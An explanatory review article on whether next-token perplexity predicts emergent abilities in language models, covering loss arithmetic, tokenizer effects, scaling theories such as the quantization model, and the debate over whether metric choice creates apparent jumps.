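# Does Next-Token Perplexity Predict New Abilities in Language Models? Small Gains in Loss, Stylistic Imitation and High Benchmark Scores

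## What perplexity measures and what is claimed for it

Perplexity is a score for how well a language model predicts text. Developers first train a language model, the program at the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, only to predict what comes next in a passage. As the scores improved over the years, the models also gained abilities nobody had directly trained them for, such as adding three-digit numbers or imitating an author's style. Researchers disagree about the connection. Some think small improvements in prediction bring new abilities, especially when prediction is already good. Others think the apparent jumps in ability come from how people score them, or that abilities depend on much besides prediction.

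### From probabilities to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a passage, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training begins with random values for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The training program then runs through real text, checks the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

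The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, in full the cross-entropy loss. If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came, then

L = −(1/n) × (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the total. A token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

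perplexity = exp(L)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If a model always spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens, including the correct one, its perplexity would be exactly 50.

Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", with invented probabilities, and give the model the first word for free.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
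|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The kettle | began | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The kettle began | to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The kettle began to | whistle | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column adds up to 7.82. Dividing by the four tokens gives an average loss of 1.96, and exp(1.96) is a perplexity of about 7.1. If a better model gives "whistle" a probability of 0.50 and leaves the rest unchanged, its loss is 1.78 and its perplexity is 5.9. Raising "kettle" from 0.02 to 0.04 instead would produce exactly the same gain, even though the first change might reflect some knowledge of what kettles do and the second a slight bias toward kitchen nouns.

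Many charts show the loss itself under the name "log-perplexity", which journalists sometimes shorten to "perplexity". A true perplexity can never be lower than 1, the value for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives perplexity scores below 1 for OpenAI's models. The chart reproduced in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) makes clear that these figures are losses.

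### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Suppose writers continue "The kettle began to" with "whistle" 50% of the time, "boil" 30% and "sing" 20%. A predictor that assigned exactly these probabilities would still average a loss of 1.03 at that point. A model that assigned the three words probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, and spread the rest over words that never come next, would average 1.57.

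In general, write p for the true frequency of each possible next token and q for the model's probability. The expected loss then splits in two:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, or the entropy floor, which does not depend on the model. The second term is the reducible loss, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In the kettle example, the floor is 1.03 and the reducible loss is 0.54.

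Nobody knows the true frequencies for real text, because almost every long passage occurs only once. The lowest possible loss is therefore unknown, and a published loss of, say, 0.8 could be just above it or far above it.

### Why scores from different sources do not compare

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second model gives the four words after "The" the same joint probability as the first model in the table does, 0.0004, but its tokenizer splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", and "whistle" into "whis" and "tle". The two models predict the sentence equally well, but the second model's total loss of 7.82 is averaged over six tokens instead of four. Its loss per token is therefore 1.30 and its perplexity is 3.7, about half the first model's.

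Bits per byte is the usual remedy. The evaluator adds up the loss over the whole text with logarithms to base 2, which gives a total in bits, and divides by the length of the text in bytes (an English letter or space takes one byte):

bits per byte = −(log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ qₙ) / number of bytes

The 24 bytes after "The" cost either model 11.3 bits, or 0.47 bits per byte, however the tokenizer cut them.

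A token to which a model assigns probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to store, if the reader of the file has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes building a modern AI system as essentially training a compressor on a very large body of data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of test text, which can affect the score more than the choice of model. Greene measured several models of the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three texts. On English news articles from 2026, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (weights), scored 0.80 bits per byte and the largest, with 14 billion, scored 0.60. The largest scored 0.56 on a papal encyclical from May 2026 and 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The models cannot have memorized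 the news or the encyclical, which appeared about a year after the models did. Joyce's novel had been in print for decades, yet it was still about three times as hard to predict.

A model can therefore improve on one kind of writing but not on another. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to measure fit separately on 546 domains of English and code, because perplexity on one kind of text may not carry over to others. Scores may not be comparable even across one company's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's published scores do not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

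### A good score and a right answer

Perplexity also differs from accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top choice is correct. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.59. A model that always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 85% of the time is more accurate, but its perplexity is worse. Its loss is 0.70, because each of its errors has a loss of 4.61.

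*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) treats the general case of this trade-off, in which a more confident model achieves lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to offset the added confidence. The paper also contains a proof, for a class of Transformers (the network design behind most language models), that if the model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. The proof does not establish how often such sequences occur in ordinary text, and lower perplexity may still go with higher accuracy over a large and varied test set.

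### What the training is for

Next-token prediction is a pretext task, which means that developers train a model on it for what the model learns in the process. Few people want the predictions themselves. The tasks people care about, such as answering medical questions, fixing software or writing a convincing imitation of Joyce, are called downstream tasks. Computer vision has the same division. Researchers trained networks to classify labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection and then used the networks for other tasks.

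A base model is a model that has only had next-token training, also called pretraining. It continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but testers can still get it to do tasks with few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before a new problem and the model continues the pattern. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

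Perplexity here means the perplexity of the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Raschka instead says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On either account, two finished products can have the same base-model perplexity but very different abilities. For this reason, Mowshowitz thinks the measure misses at least half the picture. The fairest tests of perplexity as a predictor therefore use base models, or models with the same post-training.

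### What "emergent" means

Much of the argument about new abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that performance typically stays near random up to some threshold of scale and is well above random after it. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) observe that unpredictability and the size of the jump were additions to older definitions of emergence from physics and the study of neural networks.

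So the word covers three properties, and each takes different evidence to establish.

*Absent, then present.* Two models are enough to show this. One fails at three-digit addition and a bigger one succeeds.

*Abrupt* describes the shape of the curve between the two, which is visible only across a series of models. On an arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

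Calling an ability *unpredictable* is a claim about what forecasters could have known beforehand. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the changes they had suggested.

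Wei and colleagues infer that nobody can predict an ability from small models because small models lack it. This does not follow, because an ability missing from every small model can still be predictable if some other measurement of those models changes steadily as they get closer to having it. Loss is an obvious candidate.

"Smaller" is also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues mostly ordered models by training computation and number of parameters. They also plotted some abilities against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, and noted that perplexity tracked computation closely for the two model families involved, though this might not last. The choice of measure matters because a small model trained for longer on good data can match the perplexity of a larger one, so an ability that emerges as models grow may not emerge as perplexity falls.

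Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also found a looser usage in a number of studies, which call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Stylistic imitation, writing new text that readers or statistical tests take for the work of a given author or genre, fits this usage badly. A model whose training data include an author's novels has been trained directly to predict that author's sentences, though not to produce a whole new page that passes for the author's work.

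### Three claims

The idea that small gains in perplexity bring new abilities contains three claims that evidence can test separately:

- (a) Lower perplexity goes with more ability.
- (b) Some abilities appear abruptly as perplexity falls.
- (c) A given gain in perplexity is worth more when the score is already good.

Claim (a) could be true and (b) false if every ability improved smoothly. If abrupt changes occurred throughout the range, (b) would hold without (c). The argument for (c) assumes that a model learns the common and easy patterns in text first, so that late gains come from rare and hard ones.

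Claim (c) is also the hardest to interpret, because "a given gain" can mean either an equal drop in loss or an equal share of the reducible loss, which depends on the unknown floor. For example, loss might fall from 1.0 to 0.9 and later from 0.8 to 0.75. If the floor is 0.7, the earlier fall removes a third of the reducible loss and the later one removes half. If the floor is 0.5, the earlier fall removes a fifth and the later one a sixth, so the earlier fall is the larger gain by that measure.

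These claims gained a practical use in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. Along with other measurements, it would be used to set limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. If (a) is false, a limit on perplexity does not limit what models can do. If (a) and (c) are both true, limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow larger and larger increases in ability.

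## Theoretical arguments that a small drop in loss can carry a new ability

Claim (c), that an improvement in perplexity matters more when the score is already good, predates the 2026 dispute. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Later authors have expressed parts of it mathematically.

### Why the last bits might be the deepest

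Branwen starts from the premise that the words people write depend on logic, cause and effect, history, and what the writer knows and wants. A model that predicted those words as well as possible would therefore have to use all of this. The next premise is that simple regularities, such as spelling, turn up in every sentence, so a model learns them quickly and its remaining error comes from harder things.

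Branwen illustrates the order with rough figures in bits per character, based on watching small networks learn to write one character at a time.

| What the model has picked up | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every byte equally likely) | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | just under 3 |
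| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres, a few human-sounding sentences in a row | 1 to 2 |

The early gains in loss are large, though the text is still gibberish, and the later gains are tiny. In Branwen's example, a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random loses one bit there compared with a model that always picks "she". Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, although no reader would miss the mistake. Errors such as calling a character alive and, ten sentences later, dead are even rarer, and Branwen estimates that they account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

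Branwen uses an estimate that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, which was more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. To close that gap, a model would have to know that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, follow the schemes of a dozen people at a dinner, and choose words that build toward the conclusion of an essay. Branwen concludes that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits" and that they "require the most of what we think of as intelligence".

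The essay supports this with an analogy to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, but people differ in how they handle rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put somebody in jail. A small improvement in a person's average decision could therefore matter a great deal if it came from making those rare choices better.

The argument is hard to fault for a model that already predicts text as well as people do, since such a model could answer any question in writing as well as a person could. It is much weaker about how a model would reach that level. Branwen admits that it had long felt like a magic trick, and lists several ways it could fail. The hard patterns might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. The models might be too small or have the wrong design. Or training might bring only superficial improvements, with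 the model absorbing more and more facts but never learning to reason.

GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. It was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it handled few-shot prompts much better. Branwen estimates that the loss fell by about half between the two models, from 3.3 to 1.73, but these figures are in different units. The first is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. This correction helps Branwen's case, because the new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss than Branwen estimated.

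### How an average hides a skill

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple dilution. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000. Without the skill, a model gives the right token a probability of 5%, and with it 90%. The saving on each of these tokens is

ln 0.90 − ln 0.05 = ln 18 ≈ 2.89 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. Spread over all 10,000 tokens, the saving is about 0.0003. A model with a loss of 0.8 would improve to 0.7997, and its perplexity would go from 2.2255 to 2.2249. Yet anyone who tested the skill directly, by letting the model write the token, would see it go from one success in 20 to 18 in 20. Three hundred such skills would together lower the loss by less than 0.09.

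The skill lowers the loss by 0.0003 whether the loss starts at 3 or at 0.8, so dilution supports claim (c) only when combined with Branwen's premise that late gains come from rare patterns.

The larger gap is that rare patterns need not be skills. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a copyright notice that thousands of websites repeat word for word. A model that memorizes the notice may lower its average loss by exactly as much as a model that learns to keep track of who is alive. Raising the right token's probability from 50% to 50.014% everywhere would also lower the loss by that amount, without the model learning anything specific.

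Branwen's partial answer is that memorizing is easier only at first. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition, but the internet contains far more sums than that. As examples accumulate, the table of answers becomes too big, and learning to add takes less space. This works for arithmetic because a short rule covers endless cases. No short rule produces the birthdays of minor officials or the wording of copyright notices, so a model can only memorize them. The argument doesn't establish how much of a late drop in loss comes from learning rules and how much from memorizing facts, which depends on the text and the training.

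A different worry comes from nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a blog post by a pseudonymous writer who had run chatbots on a series of these models. The post divides the enthusiasts' case into four points:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. This could continue all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A model that reached the floor would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
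4. The loss falls fast enough, at a price somebody can pay, to make models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three and disputes the fourth. The abilities people have in mind might sit in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", so close to the floor that no feasible model gets there. The sliver might even be too thin to tell apart from sampling noise.

In the example above, the two models' losses differ by an average of 0.0003 nats per token. Real models also differ on most other tokens, some for better and some for worse. If these differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an evaluator needs about 75 million tokens of test text to detect the gap at five standard errors. That is feasible, but the amount of text grows with the square of the precision, so a gap ten times smaller takes 7.5 billion tokens. When the gap is small enough, testing the skill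 directly is far easier than looking for it in the loss.

### Many abrupt gains and one smooth curve

Dilution also suggests how claim (b), that some abilities appear abruptly, could be true while the loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a quantitative theory. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta help with more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Finally, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a power law. If quantum number k is the k-th most used, it helps on a share of tokens

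p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive number and Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Each token, in the simplest version, depends on one quantum. Its average loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, its loss is

L(n) = a × [p(1) + … + p(n)] + b × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Because all the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

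L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The remaining sum is close to the integral of k^−(α+1)/Z from n to infinity, which is n^−α/(αZ). So

L(n) − a ≈ [(b − a)/(αZ)] × n^−α

The constant a is the entropy floor, and the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α. The model learns each quantum abruptly, but each one changes the average loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth.

The formula also makes claim (c) precise. Take α = 1 and choose b − a so that the reducible loss is roughly 1/n.

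| Quanta learned | Reducible loss | Drop that halves it | New quanta in that drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |

From each row to the next, the drop in loss is ten times smaller but brings ten times as many new quanta, so each unit of loss reduction brings 100 times as many. Halving the reducible loss, however low it already is, always doubles the number of quanta. The number of quanta is also a poor measure of their value, because the ones learned late are rarely needed. A thousand skills that each come up once in ten million tokens may be less useful to a user than ten that come up daily.

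Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work on an artificial problem. They gave small networks 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Separate digits identified the subtask. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, with frequencies following a power law with α = 0.4. The average loss fell as a smooth power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

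The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in many sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from the minority of tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. The loss fell sharply at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. The researchers explain this gradual improvement by supposing that those tokens depend on many quanta.

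Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed how each token's loss would change with each of the model's weights, and grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the next token continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall from largest to smallest with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with a wide range of other slopes.

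They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. If most tokens improve gradually, a smooth process may be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps. nostalgebraist argues that the shape of the loss function is a reason to expect smoothness. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 90% to 91% lowers it by only 0.01. Training therefore favors becoming passable at everything over mastering one thing, and abilities should improve gradually, from working 10% of the time to 11%. After moving a chatbot from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion, nostalgebraist could not point to a single new ability.

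This reasoning doesn't apply to the artificial problem, where a network that knows two of the three relevant digits still can't tell odd from even any better than a coin toss. Improvement is likely to be gradual when partial knowledge raises the score, but a jump is more likely when it doesn't. In July 2021, arithmetic was the only exception to gradual improvement that nostalgebraist knew of. By the time the post appeared in November, nostalgebraist had added preliminary results from a large set of tests, some of which showed sudden improvement at around 100 billion parameters, and no longer stood by every claim in the post. One of those claims was that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Later models do have abilities that GPT-3 lacked, though they have also had a great deal of post-training.

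Another weakness of the quantization model is that it treats the quanta as independent, when in practice some skills build on others. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters over up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and on 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned to copy first, and then to do simple operations on strings, find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, followed by multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. The models mostly learned a chained task after the simple tasks it combines.

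The order was similar across models, even those trained on very different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be identical order). This is decent support for Branwen's premise that models learn the hard things late. But the agreement holds only when "learned" means reaching a fixed accuracy, not when it means reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score. The tasks are also easy by design, so the results show little about what a much larger model learns in the last stretch of its training.

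If skills depend on each other, the order in which a model learns them does not depend on frequency alone. A model may be unable to learn a common compound skill until it has learned a rare skill that is part of it. Learning that rare skill could reduce the loss per token only slightly and still make several abilities possible at once.

### From single skills to combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take combinations as their subject. They begin with a puzzle. Ten times more training data changes the loss only slightly, so why does a model's behavior change so much? Their answer is that most of the loss is the entropy floor. They use a formula that other researchers had fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

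L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the estimated floor. When D goes from 100 billion to a trillion, the last term falls from 0.34 to 0.18. If the model is so large that the middle term hardly matters, the total loss falls from 1.95 to 1.79, or 8%, while the reducible loss nearly halves.

The formula also shows how much the quantization model's predictions depend on how the floor is treated. Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so α is the exponent on N. They measured α as 0.083 by fitting the Pythia models' total loss. With that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. With Chinchilla's 0.34, which comes from a fit that separates out the floor, it takes about eight times as many.

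Arora and Goyal connect reducible loss with understanding using a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but a human reader is certain that it means the councilmen, so the entropy is zero. A model that is split 50–50 about who feared violence has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that question, and all of it is reducible because the entropy is zero.

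The theory generalizes from this example through several assumptions:

- Text consists of pieces, and understanding each piece takes a fixed number of skills, which nature draws at random from a very large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece.
- A model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text, to within something like 10%.
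- The scaling law holds. Arora and Goyal don't try to explain why training works.

A model's competence at a skill is then its success rate on pieces that require the skill. In the theory, an error on a piece counts against every skill the piece requires, which is strict but avoids having to decide which skill caused the error.

Low average loss means the model makes errors on few pieces of text, but those errors could in principle all involve the same skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to rule this out. In their model, each piece draws on a few random skills, and there are far more pieces than skills, so the pieces with errors can't make up a large share of the pieces for many skills at once. The resulting guarantees are of the form "at least 80% of skills have errors in at most 16% of the pieces that need them."

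The same argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose the reducible loss has halved and the text pieces are joined in twos. Each double piece has twice the loss of a single one, so the model makes errors on double pieces about as often as it did on single pieces before the improvement. Each double piece also uses twice as many skills, which can be regrouped as random pairs. The calculation that gave a guarantee for single skills then gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four.

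With 10,000 basic skills there are about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion sets of four. The sets of four far outnumber the passages in any training text, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. As for claim (c), reducible loss might have to fall from 0.4 to 0.2 for a model to go from single skills to pairs, and from 0.2 to 0.1 for it to go from pairs to sets of four. The second drop is half the size of the first but adds far more combinations. However, the theory does not support claim (b), because it contains no jumps, and Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the better term for most tasks.

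The argument depends mostly on the assumption that reducible loss tracks errors of understanding. A model that misjudges how often a particular novelist writes "sofa" and how often "couch" has reducible loss, but no question about the meaning of the passage would reveal the error. Arora and Goyal prove that if the reducible loss at some point in the text is ε, there is always a two-way question on which the model errs with a probability of at most √(2ε), which is 20% for a loss of 0.02. But the question is whether the next word is on list A or list B, and they concede that such questions are fairly artificial. If a model's last gains come from predicting word frequencies better, the theorem about combinations doesn't apply to those gains.

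Arora and Goyal expect real text to form clusters, such as everyday writing, science and finance, and they say their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls in each cluster.

### What each drop costs, and what nobody can read off it

nostalgebraist's question about price has a numerical answer in Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ord, a philosopher, took the charts that OpenAI published in 2020 and found that halving the loss from 6 to 3 required about a million times as much computation. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, computation grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Even a 10% lower loss takes about eight times the computation. Ord remarks that in computer science, people would rarely consider a problem with costs like these tractable.

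This limits how many times developers can lower the loss, but it doesn't settle how much ability each drop adds. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and calls both leaps very perceptible. Under the 2020 law, 70 times the computation lowers the loss by only about a fifth. Ord accepts that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical score. In the quantization model they would, at least if measured by the number of skills. Each skill, or quantum, takes a fixed number of parameters in that model, so doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills, even if the loss falls only slightly.

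*thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that better algorithms and hardware together multiply effective computation by ten every 1.6 years, with no increase in investment relative to the size of the economy. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take just under ten years. Ord's reply about algorithms is that improving them reduces the computation needed for every step by the same factor, so the next step still needs far more than the last.

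Perplexity alone gives very little idea of which abilities arrive when, so even a developer who could pay for the next drop in loss would not know what it would bring. In the essay, Branwen knew of no one who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. On what a further 30% reduction in loss would add, Branwen wrote, "I don't know." By December 2020, Branwen had found almost no researcher willing to say on record which abilities models 10 or 100 times larger would have.

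Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. A skill that helps on one token in a million should appear well after one that helps on one in a thousand. Nobody knows these frequencies for most abilities that people care about. The alternative is to test models at many points in training and record the loss at which each ability appears.

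## Re-analyses of test scores: are the jumps made by the metric?

Testers need a rule for deciding when an ability has appeared before they can record the loss at which it does. The usual rule gives full marks to an exactly correct answer and none to any other. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether sudden jumps in test scores come from the models or from strict scoring rules like this one.

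### The curves that started the argument

Wei and colleagues collected eight few-shot tests on which models from five families jumped from chance to much better scores. They also listed the model size at which each ability first appeared, and the table gives a selection. Gopher and LaMDA are families of models from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

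| Task | Model family | Parameters of the first model above chance | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
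| Answering truthfully where people often repeat a falsehood | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

Different model families sometimes needed very different sizes to do the same task. On the arithmetic test where GPT-3's scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, LaMDA's did not until 68 billion. On the truthfulness test, whose makers had picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong, no GPT-3 model beat chance, while the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance.

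The models plotted on these curves are far apart in size. The Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU, and the next one plotted had 70 billion. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. With no model between the last two, we can't tell whether accuracy jumped at some size or rose steadily over the thirteenfold increase in parameters.

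To look for hidden progress, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The loss fell as the models grew, even among models whose scores were near chance. This suggests that strict scoring hides gradual improvement. But on the three tasks where the model had to write its answer, the loss curve also bent at the size where the scores jumped, which suggests that something changed in the models as well.

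### How strict scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the first possibility into a simple model. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

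| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate, but the share of perfect answers rises from about a tenth to nine tenths.

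Because p is the exponential of minus the loss, the formula can also be written as

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × loss per token)

With L = 10, lowering the loss by 0.05 always multiplies accuracy by about 1.65. That raises accuracy from 8% to 14% if the loss starts at 0.25, and from 37% to 61% if it starts at 0.10. This is a version of claim (c), that a given gain is worth more when the score is already good, and it doesn't require any premise about rare or deep patterns in text. However, it applies to the loss on the answer's tokens, not to perplexity on general text.

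Plotting accuracy against model size makes the effect look more dramatic. Suppose the loss on the answer halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Accuracy then rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model will almost certainly score zero, and a reader of the chart will conclude that it lacks the ability. Besides the metric, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute apparent jumps to tests too short to measure small accuracies and to charts with too few large models.

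They concede that errors are not really independent. The formula also assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. If the model always picks the most probable token, it can go from always getting a token wrong to always getting it right as soon as the correct token becomes the most probable, so the jump can be even sharper.

The most important premise is that loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Scaling laws show only that the average loss over a large body of text does so. In the quantization model, this average hides sudden drops, so smoothness on a given task needs separate evidence.

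### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

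Berti and colleagues object to the edit distance because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may get only one token wrong, yet its sum is off by 7,000. They also point out that the chart based on the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. These objections weaken the claim that the jump "evaporates" more than they weaken the formula, which predicts a steep rise in accuracy. A better objection is that nobody measured how well the formula fits. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say only that the match is qualitative.

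For their second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench, which used 39 metrics. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric, but they appeared under at most five. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand were on one of two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. For LaMDA, where the necessary data were public, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth.

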